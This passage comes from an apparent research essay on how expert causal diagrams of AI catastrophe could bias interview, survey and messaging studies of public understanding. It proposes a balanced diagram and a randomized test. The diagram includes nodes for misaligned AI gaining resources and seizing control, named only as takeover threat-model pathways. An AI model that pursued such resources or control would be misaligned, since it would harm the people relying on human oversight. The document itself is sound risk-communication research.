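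Two of their projects show what an early prompt can hide. In interviews in the early 1990s, people asked to talk about climate change mentioned the ozone hole, spray cans and carbon dioxide but rarely energy use. A direct question about energy would have concealed that gap. In another project, people liked the idea of smart meters because they expected advice on the electricity use of each appliance. The meters were actually meant to let companies charge more at peak hours, and explaining this early would have corrected the misconception before anyone recorded it.

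An interviewer working from the diagram with 20 takeover nodes might ask "How could AI get out of control?" and "Could people switch it off?" but ask nothing about work or politics. Suppose Carla understands half of each branch but mentions only a fifth of each without prompting. If the interviewer's questions bring out everything she knows about takeover, she will score 50% on the takeover branch and 20% on the gradual one. Reporting the branches separately wouldn't reveal that she understands both equally well.

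In the study of Tanzanian fishers, participants named an average of 3.7 causes in interviews but included 8.9 when they made maps from pictures. This is evidence that supplying ideas changes what people report. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* suggests explanations besides better recall: the fishers had already discussed the subject in the interview, and some may have felt obliged to use many of the pictures.

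A spoken question is also a weaker cue than a screen full of pictures, but even trained interviewers find it difficult to avoid giving cues. Some in the fisher study asked leading questions such as "Are fishers more aware or forced to comply?", and the researchers had to discard the direct answers to them. Studies on other topics provide evidence that prompts affect answers, but there is no direct evidence that prompts would favour takeover in interviews about AI.

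### Coding rules

Coders have to decide what to do with answers that are too vague to match a node. Suppose Ana says, "The machines take over," and Ben says, "We'll just end up with less and less say." Neither explains how it would happen, but Ana's answer matches an event node such as "AI systems seize control", while Ben's could refer to economic influence, political influence or both. If coders treat every unmatched answer as a misconception, they will mark Ben's answer wrong but accept Ana's.

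Suppose Ben makes ten statements, four that match nodes and six that are vague. His accuracy is 40% if coders count the vague ones as errors and 100% if coders exclude them.

Researchers often avoid the harsher rule. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom say coders may add codes for topics outside the expert model, and they have scientists read the interviews to mark possible misunderstandings. In *Differences in comprehending and acting on pandemic health risk information*, a study of COVID-19 advice, researchers first used codes from the expert model and then added others for anything it didn't contain.

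But researchers sometimes have reason to discard what doesn't fit. The researchers in the fisher study left out causes that had no picture so they could compare the interviews with the maps. Of the 13 instances they left out, six were about cross-border problems, such as foreign fishers in Tanzanian waters, and four were about other ways to earn a living. Both kinds of cause are closer to structural causes than a fisher's choice of net is.

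Coding also involves a lot of judgement. Two coders in the fisher study agreed 73% of the time before discussing their differences, and Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom consider 70% relatively good for a complex scheme. A rule about vague answers could therefore affect many scores. It would tilt comparisons toward takeover only if people were vaguer about gradual risks. Nobody has shown this for AI, but it is plausible, since many people in the Pennsylvania ecosystem study said things were connected without explaining how.

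### Survey items

If researchers write one survey item for each node, the survey will have the same imbalance as the diagram. With fewer items on gradual risks, it will measure understanding of those risks less reliably, so researchers could get a fairly good idea of who understands takeover but still know little about who understands gradual disempowerment. Someone who guesses on true-false items has about a 19% chance of getting at least four out of five right, but only about a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 out of 20.

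People can also pick up beliefs from survey items. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom warn that structured questions may contain clues, so the results may overstate what people know. They recommend true-false statements because these give fewer clues than multiple-choice questions. However, people who repeatedly see a false statement may later remember it as true. Twenty items about takeover would give people more to pick up, whether true or false, than five about gradual disempowerment. The imbalance could also lead people to think that the researchers mean takeover when they refer to AI risk.

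The wording of a fact can change how people understand it. Engineers call a flood with a 1% chance of happening each year a "100-year flood", which sounds more likely and more predictable to people. Event nodes are usually easy to turn into plain statements, such as "An AI system could copy itself onto other computers." Statements about level nodes often need a comparison, such as "Governments have less reason to listen to people when less of their revenue comes from income tax", and people could misunderstand them because they are complicated.

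Research on other subjects provides evidence for the effects of clues and wording. The idea that a survey dominated by takeover would change people's beliefs about AI is an inference from that research.

### The final message

Suppose an expert diagram has 20 nodes about takeover and five about gradual risks. If people miss 60% of the nodes in each branch, designers will have 12 takeover gaps to fill and three gradual ones. A designer with room for five topics who chose them in proportion to the gaps would give four to takeover.

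Few designers would be so mechanical, because the mental models approach starts with what matters for the audience's decisions. One message in the method's review addressed only one misunderstanding, about how a magnetic field's strength depends on distance from its source. A designer who thought gradual disempowerment mattered most could give it most of the brochure, even if it had few nodes.

The effect of extra space on readers is also uncertain. *Evaluating the Mental Models Approach to Developing a Risk Communication* covers written messages from one page to more than 50 and finds no clear sign that longer or shorter ones worked better. More text can hide the main point. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom criticise climate communicators for listing so many actions that it is hard to see which ones help most.

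The car experiment provides more direct evidence about the effect of how a message divides up its subject. Fischhoff and colleagues found that adding detail had small effects, but that people thought a branch more important when it was split into two. A brochure with separate headings for deception, escape and seizure of power, but only one for all gradual risks, might have a similar effect. However, the participants were judging car faults in a diagram, and readers of a brochure might respond differently.

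Testing the message might not expose the problem, because the same researchers usually write both the message and the test. If they based both on a diagram dominated by takeover, the message could do well on the test even if readers learned nothing about the slower risks.

### When broad nodes inflate scores for gradual risks

A diagram can also make people look better informed about gradual risks than they are. A node called "loss of human influence" would match almost any gloomy remark about AI, including "The robots will be in charge" from someone picturing a violent takeover. If this were the only node in the gradual branch, that person would score 100% on the branch.

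Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom suggest combining concepts that are too similar to tell apart into a more general category, so that coders agree more often. But broad categories can also hide what people know. Some fishers used "illegal fishing" and "destructive fishing gear" interchangeably, so coders recorded both as destructive gear. The researchers acknowledge that a fisher who meant two different things would have got credit for only one.

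Broad nodes also complicate the example of Ana and Ben, because redrawing the diagram could change the fraction of nodes each of them mentions. Suppose the experts merge the 20 takeover nodes in pairs, leaving ten. Ana, who mentioned ten of the original nodes, now matches five if hers formed five complete pairs, or all ten if each came from a different pair. Suppose the experts also split each of the five gradual nodes in two. Ben, who mentioned four of the original five, now matches eight if his answers covered both halves of each, but only four if they covered one half of each.

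Ana's overall score could therefore be anywhere from 25% to 50%, and Ben's from 20% to 40%. The new drawing might again put Ben ahead, or it might increase Ana's lead from 24 percentage points to 30. The branch scores could also change, from 50% to as much as 100% for Ana and from 80% to as little as 40% for Ben. Reporting scores by branch removes the effect of one branch having more nodes, but not the effect of one branch having broader nodes.

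The concern that merging concepts inflates people's scores is based mainly on reasoning. Other studies show that coders merge concepts, but they don't measure how much this raises scores.

Inflated scores for gradual risks could still lead to a message about takeover. If almost everyone matches "loss of human influence", researchers may conclude that people already understand gradual disempowerment. They will find many gaps in understanding at the narrower takeover nodes, so designers will use the space in the message to explain takeover.

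## How could a balanced diagram be drawn and tested?

Researchers can reduce these distortions by applying the same drafting rules to every branch. The diagram below follows five such rules. It has 21 nodes: two decisions, four shared causes, three nodes for each of four branches, and three outcomes. It only illustrates what a panel of experts might produce, since no panel has approved it.

### A worked diagram

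Each row of the table is for one node and lists the nodes with arrows into it. Solid arrows again mark influences that have some evidence or follow from what the nodes mean, and dashed arrows mark conjectured or disputed influences. "Pace" is an illustrative guess at how long a large change would take. "Earlier" means the arrow comes from the node's copy in the previous time slice, perhaps five years before.

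| Node | Part of the diagram | Pace | Solid arrows from | Dashed arrows from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Back binding rules on AI? | Decision | Years | 13 earlier, 18 earlier | none |
| 2. Hand one's own tasks to AI? | Decision | Months | none | none |
| 3. Competitive pressure on companies and countries | Shared cause | Months | 4 earlier | 1 |
| 4. AI capability | Shared cause | Months | 3, 4 earlier | none |
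| 5. Strength of oversight | Shared cause | Years | 5 earlier, 18 earlier | 1, 3, 14 earlier, 17 earlier |
| 6. Reliance on AI for work and decisions | Shared cause | Years | 2, 3, 4 | 15 earlier |
| 7. Amount of misaligned AI in use | Misalignment | Months | 5 | 4 |
| 8. Misaligned systems' access to money, computers and machines | Misalignment | Years | 5, 6, 7 | none |
| 9. AI systems seize control | Misalignment | Days | none | 4, 8 |
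| 10. Ease of getting dangerous help from AI | Misuse | Months | 4, 5 | none |
| 11. Number of attempts to cause mass harm | Misuse | Years | none | 10 |
| 12. An attack using AI kills a great many people | Misuse | Days | none | 10, 11 |
| 13. Most people's economic influence | Disempowerment | Decades | none | 6, 7, 14 earlier |
| 14. Most people's political and cultural influence | Disempowerment | Decades | none | 6, 7, 13 |
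| 15. Ability to take decisions back | Disempowerment | Decades | none | 6, 14 |
| 16. Institutions' dependence on the same few models | Correlated failure | Years | 6 | 3 |
| 17. Mistakes that leading models share | Correlated failure | Months | 4 | 5 |
| 18. Number of institutions failing together | Correlated failure | Days | 16, 17 | 18 earlier |
| 19. Deaths | Outcome | Days to years | 12, 18 | 9 |
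| 20. People's control over their future | Outcome | Days to decades | 9, 15 | 18 |
| 21. How well people live | Outcome | Days to decades | 12, 18 | 9, 15 |

The first outcome is the number of people AI kills, directly or indirectly. The second is whether people could still change course if most of them wanted to, and the third covers health, income and personal freedom.

Within one time slice, every arrow runs from a lower-numbered node to a higher-numbered one, so no path can return to its start. The 11 arrows marked "earlier" represent feedback. They start from seven nodes (4, 5, 13, 14, 15, 17 and 18), which therefore need a second copy.

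In the disempowerment branch, competition leads institutions to rely more on AI, which may reduce most people's economic influence and then their political influence. In the next period, the loss of political influence may lower economic influence further and weaken oversight. If people see incomes fall or several hospitals fail at once, however, they may push back by supporting binding rules, which could strengthen oversight.

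The path to takeover also builds up over time. Weak oversight leaves more misaligned AI in use, and reliance on AI gives those systems access to money and machines, which they might use to seize control. An arrow runs from the earlier copy of AI capability to the later one because AI can help build better AI. Dashed arrows also run from misaligned AI to both kinds of influence, for experts who think disempowerment would depend on misalignment.

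In one of the other two branches, capable AI with weak oversight makes dangerous help easier to get, which may lead to more attempts at mass harm and make each attempt more likely to succeed. In the other, many institutions fail together when they depend on the same few models and those models share a mistake.

An interview study doesn't need probabilities for the diagram, but calculating with it would require them, and they would be hard to get. Oversight has six incoming arrows, so even if each cause had only two possible values, experts would have to judge the chance of strong oversight in 64 situations.

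### Five drafting rules

Experts should define nodes as levels wherever they can, because an event node doesn't show any build-up before the event. The table has only two event nodes, the seizure of control and the attack. A seizure of control is by definition a short episode, so turning it into a level would misrepresent it, but the two nodes before it are levels.

The second rule is to divide every branch equally finely. *Causal knowledge engineering* (Mascaro, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows several correct ways to draw how the COVID-19 virus leads to organ failure. One arrow may be enough if doctors can only stop the virus from entering the nose and throat. If they can also prevent infection deep in the lungs, the diagram needs a node for that infection. A panel on AI risk could split a node only when somebody could act on one part without affecting the other. Applying this test strictly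 might give one branch four nodes and another three, which would be more defensible than forcing the numbers to match.

The diagram should include timescales, because the arrows don't show how long anything takes. The table gives a timescale for each node, such as "days" for an attack and "decades" for economic influence. The outcomes have ranges because a takeover could end people's control in days, while disempowerment might take decades.

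Experts should also mark disputed arrows, not just the ones everyone accepts. *The Human-AI Hybrid Delphi Model* (2025) warns that pursuing consensus can obscure experts' caveats and conflicting interpretations. Ambuehl, Bhui and Thysen (2026), in *Mental Models of Causal Structure in Economics and Psychology*, call missing arrows the key information in a causal diagram, so experts should check them as carefully as the arrows that are drawn. For example, the table has no arrow from the attack to people's control over their future, but an expert who thinks a government might respond with permanent emergency rule should ask for one.

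The last rule is to include decisions that citizens can make, since the method builds diagrams around the audience's choices. Bruine de Bruin and Bostrom point out that citizens of a democracy must decide whether to support new technologies and policies. One person's vote has almost no effect on oversight, so the first decision in the table must represent what citizens do together.

### Should poorly evidenced pathways be left out?

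Some experts might object that a diagram of expert knowledge shouldn't include conjectures. If it does, researchers may treat people as uninformed for not mentioning something nobody has established, and designers may then use space in a short message to explain it. These experts would leave gradual disempowerment out until there is better evidence that the losses reinforce one another.

The objection is reasonable, but it applies to takeover too. If a panel deleted every dashed arrow from the table, the seizure of control, the mass attack and all three disempowerment nodes would have no causes. Only correlated failure would still connect the shared causes to the outcomes. Deleting the arrows would also imply that these causes have no effect, which is a strong claim.

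A better response is to apply the same standard of evidence to every branch and reflect it in the scoring. Researchers could report one coverage score for nodes with at least one solid incoming arrow and another for all nodes. Leaving out a conjecture would then not lower a respondent's first score. The diagram should omit a pathway if no expert can explain how it would work.

### Getting the structure from experts

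Experts with the same information can still build different models. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* describes a test in which 13 European research groups estimated how much radioactive caesium people had in their bodies after the Chernobyl accident. The groups worked separately from the same data on air, soil, water and food. One group's estimates for 1989 were nearly perfect, while another's were too low for many people because it had wrongly assumed the soil would be tilled.

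Measurements revealed that mistake, but no measurements could reveal a mistake in a diagram of AI catastrophe. Panel members should therefore draw their own diagrams before they see anyone else's. *BARD* (2020) describes a system for building Bayesian networks in groups, which combines individual judgement with anonymity and a facilitator. Anonymity would make it harder for one famous takeover researcher to sway the panel.

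Mascaro and colleagues found that three experts were a good minimum for each part of their COVID-19 work. By that standard, an AI panel would need at least 12 people for the four branches if nobody covered more than one.

The panel then has to combine the maps. At the workshop on Australian forest fires, the organisers merged 13 maps into a consensus diagram that linked every pair of themes except climate and fire. A diagram with that many arrows rules out almost nothing. An AI panel would do better to discuss each disputed arrow and either draw it dashed or leave it out with a written reason.

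Asking about every pair of nodes would give all the branches the same scrutiny. The 21 nodes make 210 pairs, which is a lot for one person. *Causal Discovery Should Embrace the Wisdom of the Crowd* (2026) describes a way to share the work, in which many experts each answer questions about some of the pairs and researchers look for the graph that best fits all the answers. If three experts judged each pair, 21 experts could cover all the pairs by answering 30 questions each.

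AI researchers have used a similar procedure to estimate numbers. In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), experts individually estimate a risk model's values, discuss where they disagree and can then revise their estimates, without having to reach a consensus. But the model is already built when they start, so their estimates can't show that it lacks a pathway. *Customised Structural Elicitation* (2018) recommends settling the structure before asking for probabilities, ideally in ordinary language. That would also make coding easier.

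### Three alternatives to a single diagram

Researchers could draw **a separate diagram for each pathway**. *Customised Structural Elicitation* argues that different problems suit different structures, so takeover could be drawn as a fault tree and disempowerment as a causal loop diagram. But competition might appear in all four diagrams, and a respondent who mentioned it once could get credit four times. Separate diagrams also couldn't show how one pathway affects another.

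Separate descriptions may still be best for the public. The method that Mayer and Bruine de Bruin adapted for emerging technologies helped produce brochures about carbon capture and storage, which keeps carbon dioxide from power plants out of the atmosphere. Bruine de Bruin, Mayer and Morgan (2015) report in *Developing communications about CCS* that people wanted to compare the technology with alternatives such as wind and solar power. The team wrote a fact sheet for each of ten technologies, using the same attributes throughout. When interviewees said there was too much information at once, the team presented the brochures one at a time. Fact sheets on AI could likewise describe each pathway's speed, evidence, reversibility and possible remedies.

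**A simple overview with detailed layers** keeps the shared causes in one place. Mascaro and colleagues recommend this structure, in which each lower diagram expands part of the one above. Not every part needs expanding. Their overview had a node for epidemiology that they never intended to develop, because other teams were already working on it. An AI project could end up with an unbalanced diagram if it produced 20 detailed nodes for takeover and then ran out of time for disempowerment. Coders could avoid this by scoring only the overview and using the lower layers to judge how specific an answer was.

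**A simulation model**, such as a stock-and-flow model, could show which disagreements matter. If removing the arrow from political to economic influence barely changed the results, experts would have less reason to argue about it. But the model would depend on guessed numbers and make a poor checklist for coders. *Eliciting Model Structures for Multivariate Probabilistic Risk Analysis* also cites evidence that many people, including scientists, trust model predictions too much in emergencies.

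The overview with layers seems best for comparing lay and expert beliefs, and the 21-node diagram could serve as the overview. Maps that people build themselves would probably need fewer nodes. *Evaluating the Application of the Mental Model Mapping Tool (M-Tool)* cut 27 causes to 15 to avoid overwhelming fishers, keeping those mentioned in at least three earlier interviews. In an AI study, the same rule could remove correlated failure simply because few people had thought of it.

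### Testing whether the drawing matters

A test needs two diagrams that the same experts accept as fair summaries of what they know. One could be the balanced diagram above. The other could have the same decisions, shared causes and outcomes but divide its 12 branch nodes differently, with eight for misalignment and takeover, two for misuse, and one each for disempowerment and correlated failure. If the experts rejected the second diagram as inaccurate, the test couldn't separate the effect of drawing choices from the effect of inaccuracy.

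The test has three parts.

| Part | What differs | Result that would reveal bias |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | Coders use one diagram or the other on the same transcripts | The largest gaps, or the ranking of respondents, change more between diagrams than between coders using the same one |
| Prompts | New respondents answer follow-up questions based on one diagram or the other | One group is more likely to explain a gradual pathway |
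| Messages | Other new respondents read a message based on one diagram or the other | One group is more likely to call takeover the likeliest route to catastrophe, although neither message discusses likelihood |

For the coding part, researchers could interview 40 people with open questions that don't come from either diagram. Two coders would score every transcript against the balanced diagram, and two others against the takeover-heavy one. None of the four should have helped draw the diagrams or know what result the researchers expect. *Eliciting mental models of science and risk for disaster communication*, a review of 44 articles, lists researcher influence among the challenges of designing such studies.

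Each diagram needs two coders because coders often disagree. Ambuehl and colleagues describe a study in which people wrote down what they thought had caused inflation, and two research assistants turned the answers into causal diagrams. When one assistant drew a link, the other drew it 77% of the time. They produced identical diagrams for 51% of the answers. When one assistant's diagram included an indirect effect, where one thing affects the outcome through another, the other assistant drew the same diagram only 21% of the time.

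Explanations of gradual disempowerment consist largely of indirect effects, such as people losing wages and then political influence, so comparing whole diagrams would be unreliable. Coders should record nodes and individual links, and researchers should check whether coders agree less on the gradual branches.

Changes in the largest gaps would matter more in practice than changes in the overall coverage scores, because the gaps affect what goes into the message.

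To test the prompts, researchers would ask everyone the same opening question, then randomly assign each person to one of the two sets of follow-up questions. Random assignment should make the groups similar in knowledge on average, so if more people in one group could later explain a gradual pathway, the difference would probably come from the prompts.

The messages would go to different people, again at random. The same person should write both, at the same length and reading level. The main question should be which route to catastrophe is most likely, with sudden takeover, misuse, gradual disempowerment, correlated failure, "something else" and "none of these" as options. Better recall of takeover wouldn't be evidence of bias, because people who read more about it will remember more about it.

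### How many people would the test need?

Suppose 50% of people who read one message choose takeover as the likeliest route, compared with 60% of those who read the other. Researchers usually want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference, called 80% power, and at most a 5% chance of reporting one when none exists. The number of people needed in each group is about

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

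where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two shares, 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 0.5 and 0.6, the result is about 385 people per group. Detecting a change from 50% to 55% would take about 1,560 per group, so a test with 385 could easily miss a small effect.

Two prompt groups and two message groups would need 1,540 people. Another 385 could answer the message study's main question without reading either message, which would show whether the takeover-heavy message raised the share choosing takeover or the balanced one lowered it. Interviewing the 770 people in the prompt groups for half an hour each would produce 385 hours of recordings. Collecting written answers online would be more practical, although people might explain less.

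Researchers should choose one main outcome for each part before they collect data. If they tested five unrelated outcomes at the 5% level and no real differences existed, they would have about a 23% chance of getting at least one false positive.

A follow-up could test whether the first message has a lasting effect. In the carbon capture research, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues report that people who first read one-sided positive appeals, with little or no factual information, interpreted a balanced brochure more positively than people who first read negative ones. In the AI study, everyone could read the same balanced brochure two weeks after the first message and then answer the main question again. If the groups still differed, correcting the diagram later wouldn't fully undo the effect of the first message.
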